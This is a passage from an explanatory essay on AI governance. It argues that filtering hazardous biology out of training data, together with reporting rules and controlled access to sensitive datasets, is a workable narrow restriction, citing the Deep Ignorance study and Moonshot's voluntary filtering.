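Dangerous biology is a better candidate for a narrow restriction. No program can quickly check whether a biological procedure would work, so a model can't easily practise the subject as it practises code. Some of the relevant data also come from a few laboratories. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this kind of restriction by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text filtered to remove hazardous biology. The resulting models knew much less about the removed subject, and the study found no loss of unrelated abilities.

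The medical experiment and *Deep Ignorance* both suggest that other text cannot easily replace specialist knowledge that a thorough filter removes. General programming gave Moonshot's model much of what the filter had removed, but general biology may not do the same for hazardous biology. But a model can sometimes regain withheld knowledge after training, so a filter cannot be the only safeguard.

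For data this sensitive, Caputo suggests two kinds of rule. One would require developers to report when they train on specified types of data, which would trigger tests of the finished model. A model specialised in biological research, for example, might face stricter requirements than others. The other would have a government or private body hold certain data, give access only to vetted researchers, and track copies so that investigators could trace a leak to its source. He thinks existing controls on sensitive nuclear and biological research show that some version of this could work.

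Controlled access suits data that nobody has published yet. The ratings by Sastry and colleagues would be more favourable to a regulator for such data, because it has few owners and they can still withhold it. Controlled access cannot keep papers already on the web out of training. Only a filter applied by each developer can do that, and a filter that is too broad would also make the model worse at ordinary medicine.

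Rival countries may also find narrow restrictions easier to accept than broad ones. Moonshot filtered its model voluntarily, although it was competing with American companies that have far more compute. The week before, China had proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malicious software. A government that would never give up training on most of the web to slow its own developers may still want to keep attack tools away from others.
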